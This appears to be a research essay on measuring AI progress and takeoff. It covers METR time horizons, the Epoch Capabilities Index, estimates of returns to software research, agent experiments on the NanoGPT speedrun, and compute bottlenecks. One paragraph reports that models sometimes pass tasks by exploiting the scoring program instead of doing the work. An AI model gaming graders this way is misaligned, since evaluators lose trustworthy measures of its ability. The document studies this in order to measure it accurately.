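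An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Within METR, Cunningham has raised the similar worry that most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so consistently misjudging them would distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. Suppose a trend covers six doublings of 89 days each, but the longest tasks really take half as long as METR estimates. The trend then covers only five doublings in the same period, so the doubling time is 107 days.

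Doublings in task length may not all be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. About three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie in this easier range, which may explain some of the apparent speed of progress in 2024.

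The easy stretch cannot explain the later growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it. Between that model and Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon grew from one hour to 12, doubling about every three and a half months. If METR leaves out the tasks that the public can read, Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, and the doubling time is a little over four months. So growth on tasks of this kind was probably faster in 2025 than the long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months, though its exact pace is uncertain.

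### Where the tasks run out

METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five of these, and none is longer than 30 hours. When a model succeeds on most of them, the results give little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. For this reason, Cotra, who works at METR, did not take Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But she noted that the 2019 to 2025 trend would have implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 was more than halfway there by February.

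Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about three times the true length of a task, and 80% of expert estimates within about four times. When task times are noisy, the longest ones tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggested that Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25% to 40% lower, but METR warned against relying on this figure because the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

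A few tasks can change a horizon estimate substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR used only the private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to the 7 hours 11 minutes mentioned above. Almost all of the drop came from a group of five machine-learning tasks called RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR accepted the high scores as probably legitimate.

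Because of the shape of the curve METR fits, a model can improve and still get a lower 50% horizon, METR's headline number. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although its 80% horizon nearly doubled. A steep fitted curve implies that a strong model almost never fails a very short task, so a few such failures make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

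Models also sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR's reviewers look for such runs and re-score them, but the right score isn't obvious. If a model makes ten attempts at a long task, with five honest successes, three cheats and two failures, counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 50%, counting them as successes gives 80%, and dropping them gives 71%. In June 2026 METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

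### Fifty per cent, eighty per cent and the chance of failing along the way

METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is usually more relevant to someone who wants to hand work to a model, and even 80% reliability may be far too low for work that is hard to check. But the gap between the two horizons depends on what kind of curve the analyst fits.

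Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler picture. Suppose that a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, as measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional *h* of length:

> chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Under this constant hazard, a single number describes the model completely, and the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival data that Gus Hamilton fitted to METR's results, adds a second number:

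> chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's curve. If *k* is less than 1, the risk of failure per minute is lower in longer tasks. METR's Weibull fit for Opus 4.6, corrected for noise, put the 50% horizon at 6 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon at 1 hour 14 minutes. A constant risk would put the 80% horizon at about 2 hours 12 minutes, so these figures imply a *k* of about 0.66.

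The choice between curves matters most for tasks longer than any in the suite. On a task four times as long as the model's 50% horizon, the constant hazard gives a 6% chance of success, the Weibull curve with *k* at 0.66 gives 18%, and METR's curve with β at 0.6 gives 30%. Forecasts of how often a model could complete a project of several days therefore depend heavily on the curve. METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting the data by how well each predicted held-out results. A version of its usual curve with one steepness for all models did best, but the ordinary version and the Weibull curve were close behind. The data therefore can't yet show which curve to trust for tasks longer than those in the suite.

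Higher reliability is even harder to measure. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks containing errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### Tasks that a program can mark

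In METR's follow-up work, horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. Success rates also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

In November 2026 METR released an updated plot that includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite and tasks that are more open-ended (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially but models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. One new task asked models to design evaluations for METR's researchers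 to use, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test is a large part of AI research, so the evaluation-design result bears more directly on the feedback loop than another doubling of the time horizon on well-specified coding tasks would.

Records of real work also suggest that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026 edition) estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore around three hours or less in October. Five months earlier, METR's suite had already put the best public model's horizon at 16 hours or more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are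 Wrong* (2026), concludes that benchmark extrapolations badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He adds that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

Naam has a strong case about the level, but OpenAI's figures support METR on the pace more than he allows. If a curve of METR's kind applies to these tasks, the two bands imply between one and a half and three doublings of the 50% horizon in seven months, or one every two and a half to five months. METR's recent doubling times fall inside that range. The calculation is rough, because it uses only two bands of task length and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. It suggests that the horizon on real research tasks may lag the benchmark by about a year but grow at a similar rate.

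### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models will eventually complete even the hardest tasks in any suite that one organisation builds and times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) partly avoids this problem by combining many existing benchmarks, so that harder ones can be added as models saturate the old ones. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method also used for school exams, which estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through a third model tested on both. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, a score of 150 on the ECI has meaning only relative to other models, whereas a two-hour horizon refers to something a person does in two hours.

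The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Epoch's undated "AI capabilities progress has sped up" and its other tables. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026 (Epoch AI, "GPT-6 Astra", September 2026). Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at some 15 points a year. A later Epoch calculation, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year. Growth in the best score therefore sped up once, in 2024, and has been close to steady since. If the pace had doubled again when GPT-5 came out, Astra would have scored about 180.

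A straight line on the ECI and a straight line on a logarithmic plot of time horizons mean similar things, because in both kinds of model a steady gain multiplies the odds of success on a given task by a constant factor each year. At rates of 15 ECI points and three horizon doublings a year, one doubling corresponds to about five points. The choice of scale still affects whether a trend appears to bend, but both measures show progress speeding up around 2024.

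Epoch AI found the speed-up on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. In both fields, companies can train models by rewarding checkable answers, a method called reinforcement learning. Progress did not accelerate in the same way on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. This pattern suggests that the new training method caused much of the 2024 speed-up. The gain could be a one-off that fades once companies use a large share of their training compute for reinforcement learning.

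### What the trend would do if compute slowed

Both trends come from years in which companies kept increasing their training compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has also depended on this scaling, and that shortages of power or capital may limit future scaling. Anyone who extrapolates a horizon to 2030 is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that compute will keep growing at the same rate.

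*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what happens without that assumption. In the model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve because companies also spend compute on research. Slower compute growth therefore slows the horizon's growth through both smaller training runs and slower algorithmic progress. Since horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute. For example, if compute and horizons have both been quadrupling every year and compute then only doubles each year, horizons will eventually double each year too, and going from a one-day to a one-month horizon will take twice as long.

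They applied this to OpenAI's projection of its compute and found that a one-month horizon at 80% success would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation predicts. The delay is this long partly because the 80% horizon starts low and needs many doublings to reach a month.

This forecast covers what happens if AI does not start to drive research. The model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute, which excludes a software intelligence explosion from the start, so its results are not evidence against one. They do show that extrapolating METR's chart to 2030 requires assumptions about chip production and investment as well as algorithms. If compute growth slows and time horizons continue to double at the old rate, the assumed proportionality between them must be wrong, which would be good evidence that something else had become the main source of progress.

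### Which claims a line or a bend can test

The trends are strong evidence that AI progress did not stall in 2025 or 2026, at least on work that a program can grade. If takeoff starts when AI can do research projects that take a person a month, the current horizon and its doubling time also give a rough start date, subject to the uncertainty already described. How long takeoff then lasts is a separate question that depends on whether growth speeds up afterwards.

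A runaway loop would make the horizon follow a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic fits for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fit much better than the others. This is weak evidence against a later explosion, because AI did little of the research in those years and even a loop with returns of 1.5 looks nearly exponential for its first two doublings. Some forecasters argue that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon. METR wrote in a January note that one forecast of the first fully automated coder can move from 2028 to 2050 depending on how sharply the curve bends, and that there is little data on how sharply it does.

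Anyone who sees a bend in the trend still has to explain its cause. A rise of 15 points a year is consistent with any mixture of more training compute, more researchers, more experiments and more help from AI. Companies could have raised the pace in 2024 by spending more on reinforcement learning, which would be weak evidence about takeoff. AI could also have begun to speed up its own development, which would be much stronger evidence. An apparent bend could also be a single jump. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), grants that on public models alone one can argue that there was one step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

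Telling these apart requires data on inputs, which companies mostly keep private. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR needed an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

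## Measuring the returns to software research

Whether AI research would keep speeding up once AI did the work depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, which trends in capability can't show. The returns to software research, *r*, measure this. In the simplest version of the growth law, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 once AI does all the research. To estimate *r*, a researcher needs an output series for algorithmic efficiency and an input series for research effort, usually a count of papers, staff or chips. For AI both series are poor, and the published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

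### Chess engines, solvers and image classifiers

The best records come from chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. The paper measured input by the number of tests completed each day. It measured output by the engine's rating from 2013 to 2024, counting a gain of about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency.

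Stockfish's tests grew by 23% a year and its efficiency by 55%, and dividing the second figure by the first gives an *r* of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole growth law to the same data and got 0.825. Dividing growth rates works only if both series have settled into steady growth, and Stockfish's had not. With the fitted values, and tests still growing at 23%, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 19% a year, a third of its actual pace. The choice of method alone therefore moves the estimate for chess from above the threshold of 1 to below it. The fitted estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so it doesn't exclude 1.

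Most fields have no daily records. For four of them, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the people who had published on the subject. They therefore used Bayesian estimation, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it to those that fit the data. Their starting 90% range for *r* was 0.03 to 37.5, and a single observation per field narrowed it considerably.

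| Field and period | Efficiency doubled every | Median *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

(SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits, as in scheduling.)

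Only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and its output figure has the weakest support of the four. Erdil and colleagues based it on a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and on an assumption that hardware doubles every two years. The intervals also hold only if the growth law is right, and one observation per field is not enough to test that.

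Even a precise *r* would not settle how long a takeoff lasts, because that also depends on the separate values of λ (how well researchers work in parallel) and β (how fast ideas get harder to find). When input and output both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. Erdil and colleagues illustrated this problem with figures for American productivity and research from 1948 to 2014. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations provide only about three observations' worth of information for separating λ from β.

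Progress may also cause some of the growth in input, if people move into a field because it is already progressing quickly. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this in the chess data and found none. They say the bias could go in either direction.

### The estimate for language models

Forethought compares software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and concludes that *r* is probably above 1. This comparison favours that conclusion because it leaves out compute, which has grown faster than staff at AI companies.

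Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* in two ways. They first used counts of published papers as the input for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates were all above 1, with language models highest, but the uncertainties were very large and the intervals for the three fields overlapped.

Then they used figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. All the growth rates are natural logarithms, so 1.1 means that a quantity roughly triples each year. They took algorithmic efficiency to be growing at 1.1, compute at 1.3 (about 3.7-fold a year) and staff at 0.85 (about 2.3-fold). To combine compute and staff into a single input, they weighted each by its estimated share of research spending, about 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for staff:

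> growth of research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15
>
> r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is close enough to 1 that a small change in one growth rate would move *r* to the other side of 1. If OpenAI's compute had grown 3.4-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold, *r* would be 1. The table changes one figure at a time.

| What changes | *r* |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 |
| Compute's share of spending is 0.59 | 0.99 |
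| Compute's share of spending is 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Compute grows 3-fold a year | 1.08 |
| Staff are the only input | 1.29 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 0.80 |
| Algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 1.09 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 2.00 |

Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute's share lies between 0.59 and 0.75, and no value in that range raises *r* above 1. The growth rates affect *r* far more. Cunningham and colleagues get an *r* of 1 in their calibration by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The estimate of 0.96 also relies on the tripling of efficiency, the most important figure in both calculations, so their result is not independent support for it.

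The input series also leaves out the academic research that OpenAI's staff read and use. Ho and Whitfill think that academic staff and compute have grown more slowly than those of the AI companies, which would make *r* higher than 0.96. If outside research supplies a third of the relevant effort and grows by 20% a year, total input grows at about 0.83 and *r* rises to 1.33. Nobody knows what share outside research actually supplies, partly because many academic ideas don't work at the scale of the leading models.

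Using a single average growth rate for research output means assuming that software improved at a constant rate, and Ho and Whitfill call the evidence for that quite weak. Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. If so, an average over the whole period overstates the growth rate before they arrived and understates it afterward.

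All these figures apply when compute grows along with everything else. They are lower when compute is fixed, as in a software intelligence explosion.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers cannot directly observe the algorithmic efficiency of the leading models, so they estimate how much of a model's ability its training compute explains and attribute the rest to algorithms. Economists measure productivity growth the same way, as the growth left over after they account for workers and machines. Any error in the compute figures causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic efficiency, and companies have published little about training compute since 2024.

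Unsurprisingly, the estimates differ. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of 3-fold a year, which covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. For the whole process of building a model, a 2025 estimate by Whitfill and colleagues is 3.5-fold a year, and a 2026 estimate by Ho is 10-fold. As the table shows, 3.5-fold corresponds to an *r* barely above 1, and 10-fold to an *r* of 2. Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress in pretraining, at a rate that depended on the scale of the training run.

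One can avoid the subtraction by fixing a target and recording the resources needed to reach it. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* does this with the falling cost of training in a public contest, because most data on algorithmic progress come from analysing papers. By a similar measure, the training time needed to match the quality of the 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That averages about 2.5-fold a year, which would put *r* at 0.8 if the input figures for OpenAI applied. They probably don't, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and matching it takes few of the techniques that companies now spend money on.

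The remainder also includes better data. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is data progress, meaning everything from filtering pretraining text to spending large sums on data for later training. If he is right, some of the growth that the formula attributes to researchers and chips came from data, which the formula omits. For example, if half of the measured growth in efficiency came from data that companies bought, research would account for growth of 0.55 instead of 1.1, and *r* would be 0.48.

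Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning it lets a model learn more from the same data. If they are right, data need not become a bottleneck. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a model learns more per word from a cleaner dataset, so better data could also look data-augmenting.

The effect of data on takeoff depends on whether AI can supply it. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-time gain, but that companies can expand the supply of data for later training, and that AI systems could help design the practice environments used in reinforcement learning. If AI can do this well, data work is one more kind of software research and is part of the feedback loop. If good data have to come from human experts or slow experiments in the world, software progress will depend on an input that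 automated researchers can't multiply. Companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, so outsiders can't estimate how large this third input is.

### What one per cent costs a person

The clearest public record of research effort on language models comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of the techniques have spread beyond the contest. Contributors developed Muon, a rule for updating a network's weights during training, for the speedrun, and developers have since used it in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

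METR (2026) used the contest in July to estimate the cost of research progress. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model, Opus 4.6, estimate the hours spent on every record from the code and the discussion around it. For the six records with both figures, the model's estimates were about 37% lower than the contributors', so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. The result was about 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

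The price of each percentage gain stayed roughly level while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the growth law, this means that β is close to zero, so ideas are not getting harder to find, and *r*, which is λ divided by β, would be very large. METR doubts that the price would stay level over a wider range, and the estimate of *r* is sensitive to small changes in β. If the price had doubled over the same stretch, β would be 1, and *r* would also be 1 if λ were 1.

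Another reading of the same data gives an *r* of only about 0.5. METR estimates that cumulative spending on labour rose from about $50,000 at the nineteenth record to $250,000 at the eighty-second, or 2.3 doublings, while efficiency doubled about 1.2 times. This *r* is too low because the contest built on decades of earlier research that the spending total leaves out. Counting that research would raise the starting total and make the new spending a smaller proportional increase. The same dataset is therefore compatible with an *r* of roughly 0.5 and with an *r* too large to measure, depending on how one treats work it doesn't record.

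That unrecorded work is substantial. One of the two contributors estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and discussion. METR's total of 1,650 hours for all 82 records excludes such time. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of reading and experiments, while the language model's estimate was seven. METR also found that an original idea took about eight times as much effort per 1% improvement as one imported from elsewhere, since somebody else had already done the work of developing the imported idea.

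### Agents that run out of ideas

METR then gave AI agents the same problem. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget. Six models started from record 78, which trains in about 86 seconds, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. The agents spent most of the money on experiments, for which they had 32 chips.

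The gains recorded for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their final programs, because training time varies by chance from run to run. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and has a horizon of $2,300. Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and has the longest horizon, $3,300, which would pay a person for 22 hours. At METR's price, human contributors would have made training about 4% faster for the full $10,000.

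The horizons are sensitive to the assumed price of human work. If 1% costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if 1% costs $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The speedup is more robust because it doesn't depend on what people cost. The contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of the two best models' changes, though he described most of them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected two changes because they were fitted too closely to the contest's exact target.

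METR's experiment covers agents working alone, but most AI research in 2026 is done by people working with AI, who might do much better. In an April note, METR (2026) counted four recent speedrun records credited to AI agents.

The pattern of fast early gains followed by very little is what Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, set out to explain. They compare an algorithm to an apple tree and each possible improvement to an apple. People can reach every apple, slowly. Agents pick faster but only up to a certain height. If *h* is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share still on the tree is

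> h × e^(−p×(human spending) − q×(agent spending)) + (1 − h) × e^(−p×(human spending))

where *p* and *q* are the rates at which a dollar spent on people and on agents finds apples. Agent spending appears only in the first term, so no amount of it touches the high apples.

Suppose that agents can reach 40% of the apples, that every $10,000 of human work finds 63% of the apples that remain, and that agents find the apples within their reach at ten times the human rate. If each works alone, agents are ahead of people for about the first $5,000, when both have picked about 40%. Another $5,000 brings people to 63%, while agents stay at about 40%. A company using both would do better to switch from agents to people after about $1,800, because from then on a dollar of human work finds more apples. By that point agents have picked a third of the apples, which would have cost about $4,100 in human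 work, so the company has saved about $2,300. It then goes back to paying people, who find the same share of the remaining apples per dollar as before.

Cunningham and Shetty conclude that each new generation of agents produces a jump in efficiency, while the long-run rate of progress stays the same. They expect the jumps to be hard to tell apart in practice, because companies release models often and each human discovery creates new work for agents.

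In the growth law, a single number, efficiency, describes the state of a field, and a unit of research has the same effect whoever supplies it. Forecasters rely on this assumption when they estimate *r* from the history of human research and apply it to a workforce of AI systems. If agents plateau, that inference fails. Doubling the number of agents would barely raise efficiency, so the return to agent research would approach zero even if the return to human research were 1.5. A company with a million copies of such a model would finish the easy improvements sooner and then plateau. An analyst who estimated *r* by dividing growth rates while a new model was still making those improvements would also overestimate it, because the burst of progress would soon end.

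A plateau doesn't rule out an explosion, though, because each generation of models may reach higher than the last. Cunningham and Shetty's condition for self-improvement is that doubling the agents' time horizon improves their research enough to more than double the next generation's horizon. Whether it does depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' present reach, which nobody has counted. Their model also makes simplifications that could matter, such as treating the chance of finding one improvement as independent of the others already found.

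The evidence for a hard ceiling is thin. In METR's runs, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped improving early, but the newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. Each doubling of spending brought roughly the same gain, a pattern in which returns shrink steadily but do not end. The agents were also held back by starting from record 78, which already included work by AI and some of the easy improvements.

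The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 among the newer models that METR did not test. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers all three in 153 runs on a different version of the contest, which concerns only the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the network. In its best run, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting program and the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had closed about 41% after a day and kept improving for more than a week.

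These are a company's own tests, and the runs differ greatly in length. GPT-5.5's best run lasted about a day. The starting program was also well behind the human record, which left many easy improvements to find, whereas METR started its agents close to the record. Some of the gains may also come from memorized solutions. When METR started agents from an older speedrun record, it found that their training data had included later solutions.

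## Measuring whether computing power is the bottleneck

The estimates of *r* for language models come from years in which AI companies added chips and staff together. If AI supplied many times more research labour to a company with a fixed stock of chips, much of that labour might sit idle while experiments ran. How much this would slow progress depends on how well research labour can replace experimental compute.

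### The substitution formula

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula. Let *L* be research labour, *K* experimental compute and *Y* the speed of software progress:

> Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is above 0, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, K^α × L^(1 − α), in which extra labour always helps but less than in proportion. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and compute limits the speed of progress however much labour a company adds. Many studies instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means a σ below 1.

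Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, and today's labour, compute and speed all equal 1. If ρ is negative and labour grows while compute stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and speed, *Y*, approaches a ceiling of (1/2)^(1/ρ). That ceiling is 32 times today's speed if ρ is −0.2 and about 5.7 times if ρ is −0.4.

| Research labour | Speed if ρ = 0 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = −0.4 |
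|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Doubling the labour gives almost the same result in all three columns. The gap between 1.40 and 1.38 is about 1%, far smaller than the error in any existing measure of research output. Yet progress can reach 32 times today's speed under one value of ρ and stays below six times under the other. We therefore can't tell the two values apart using data from companies whose mix of staff and chips has changed only a little.

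The ceiling also depends on the weights, which are equal here only for convenience. Raising compute's weight to two thirds lowers the ceilings from 32 and 5.7 to 7.6 and 2.8.

### What a fixed stock of chips does to r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gave compute a weight of roughly two thirds when they estimated *r*. If that weight is compute's exponent in the Cobb-Douglas formula, labour's exponent is one third, and doubling labour with the same chips raises research effort by only 26%.

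In the growth law, research effort now rises with the cube root of labour, so an explosion would need *r*/3 to exceed 1, which means an *r* above 3. Dividing by 3 reduces Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI from 0.96 to 0.32, and their higher estimates from counts of papers also fall below 1. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) has a scenario that gives compute an exponent of one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. If labour's exponent is also one half, an explosion would need an *r* above 2.

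With a negative ρ, the penalty starts at the same size and then grows, because each further increase in labour adds less. Suppose *r* is 3 and the weights are equal. Labour's share is half at first, so *r* times that share is 1.5 and progress accelerates. If ρ is −0.4, labour's share falls to a third once AI has multiplied research labour by 5.7, and progress slows from then on. If ρ is −0.2, this happens after a 32-fold increase. Software progress could therefore accelerate for a while before limited computing power slows it.

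### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI companies, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that responds by buying much more compute per employee can evidently substitute compute for researchers easily, while one that keeps the same mix needs them in fixed proportions.

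With research compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, so they changed the input to research compute divided by training compute, which is the number of such experiments a company can run. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

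The same history can support both answers. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, and a company starts using 100 times as much research compute per employee. That 100-fold response to a tenfold price change means σ is 2. Now suppose the company's largest training runs also grew 100-fold. It can then run no more full-size experiments per employee than before, although each now costs ten times as much relative to a researcher's salary, so σ is 0 when measured in full-size experiments.

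According to Whitfill and Wu, if σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the usual one, that *r* exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, growth without limit requires ideas to get easier to find as a field advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, a constant team of human researchers could start an explosion on its own, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. The paper had no data series for research compute, so it used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, so the second estimate depends entirely on how headcount changed with prices and with the size of training runs. The headcounts include product and operations staff. In one check, calculating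 compute prices differently lowered the estimate of 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 but too imprecise to rule out 1.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. They still trust the raw-compute data more. Which estimate is right depends on whether researchers have to test ideas near full scale. Someone who can predict the result of a full-size run from a run a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. A constant factor like this does not affect whether progress explodes, but the shortage of compute would ease if AI researchers kept getting better at such predictions.

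### An elasticity borrowed from factories

Before this estimate existed, Epoch AI had used one from manufacturing. A 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch argued that complementarity this strong would make a software-only singularity die out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

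Replying in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson accepted that compute might be a bottleneck but doubted that factory data could show how severe it is. Economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal weights gives ceilings from about 2 to 100. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. An explosion would change the ratio by a factor of many thousands, and the table above shows how little a doubling reveals about a change that large.

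Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to give a ρ closer to zero. Charles Jones, whose growth law the takeoff models use, suggested in 2003 that firms cannot use a sudden influx of workers well until they invent production methods suited to it. A factory may need years for that, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks. Factory data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

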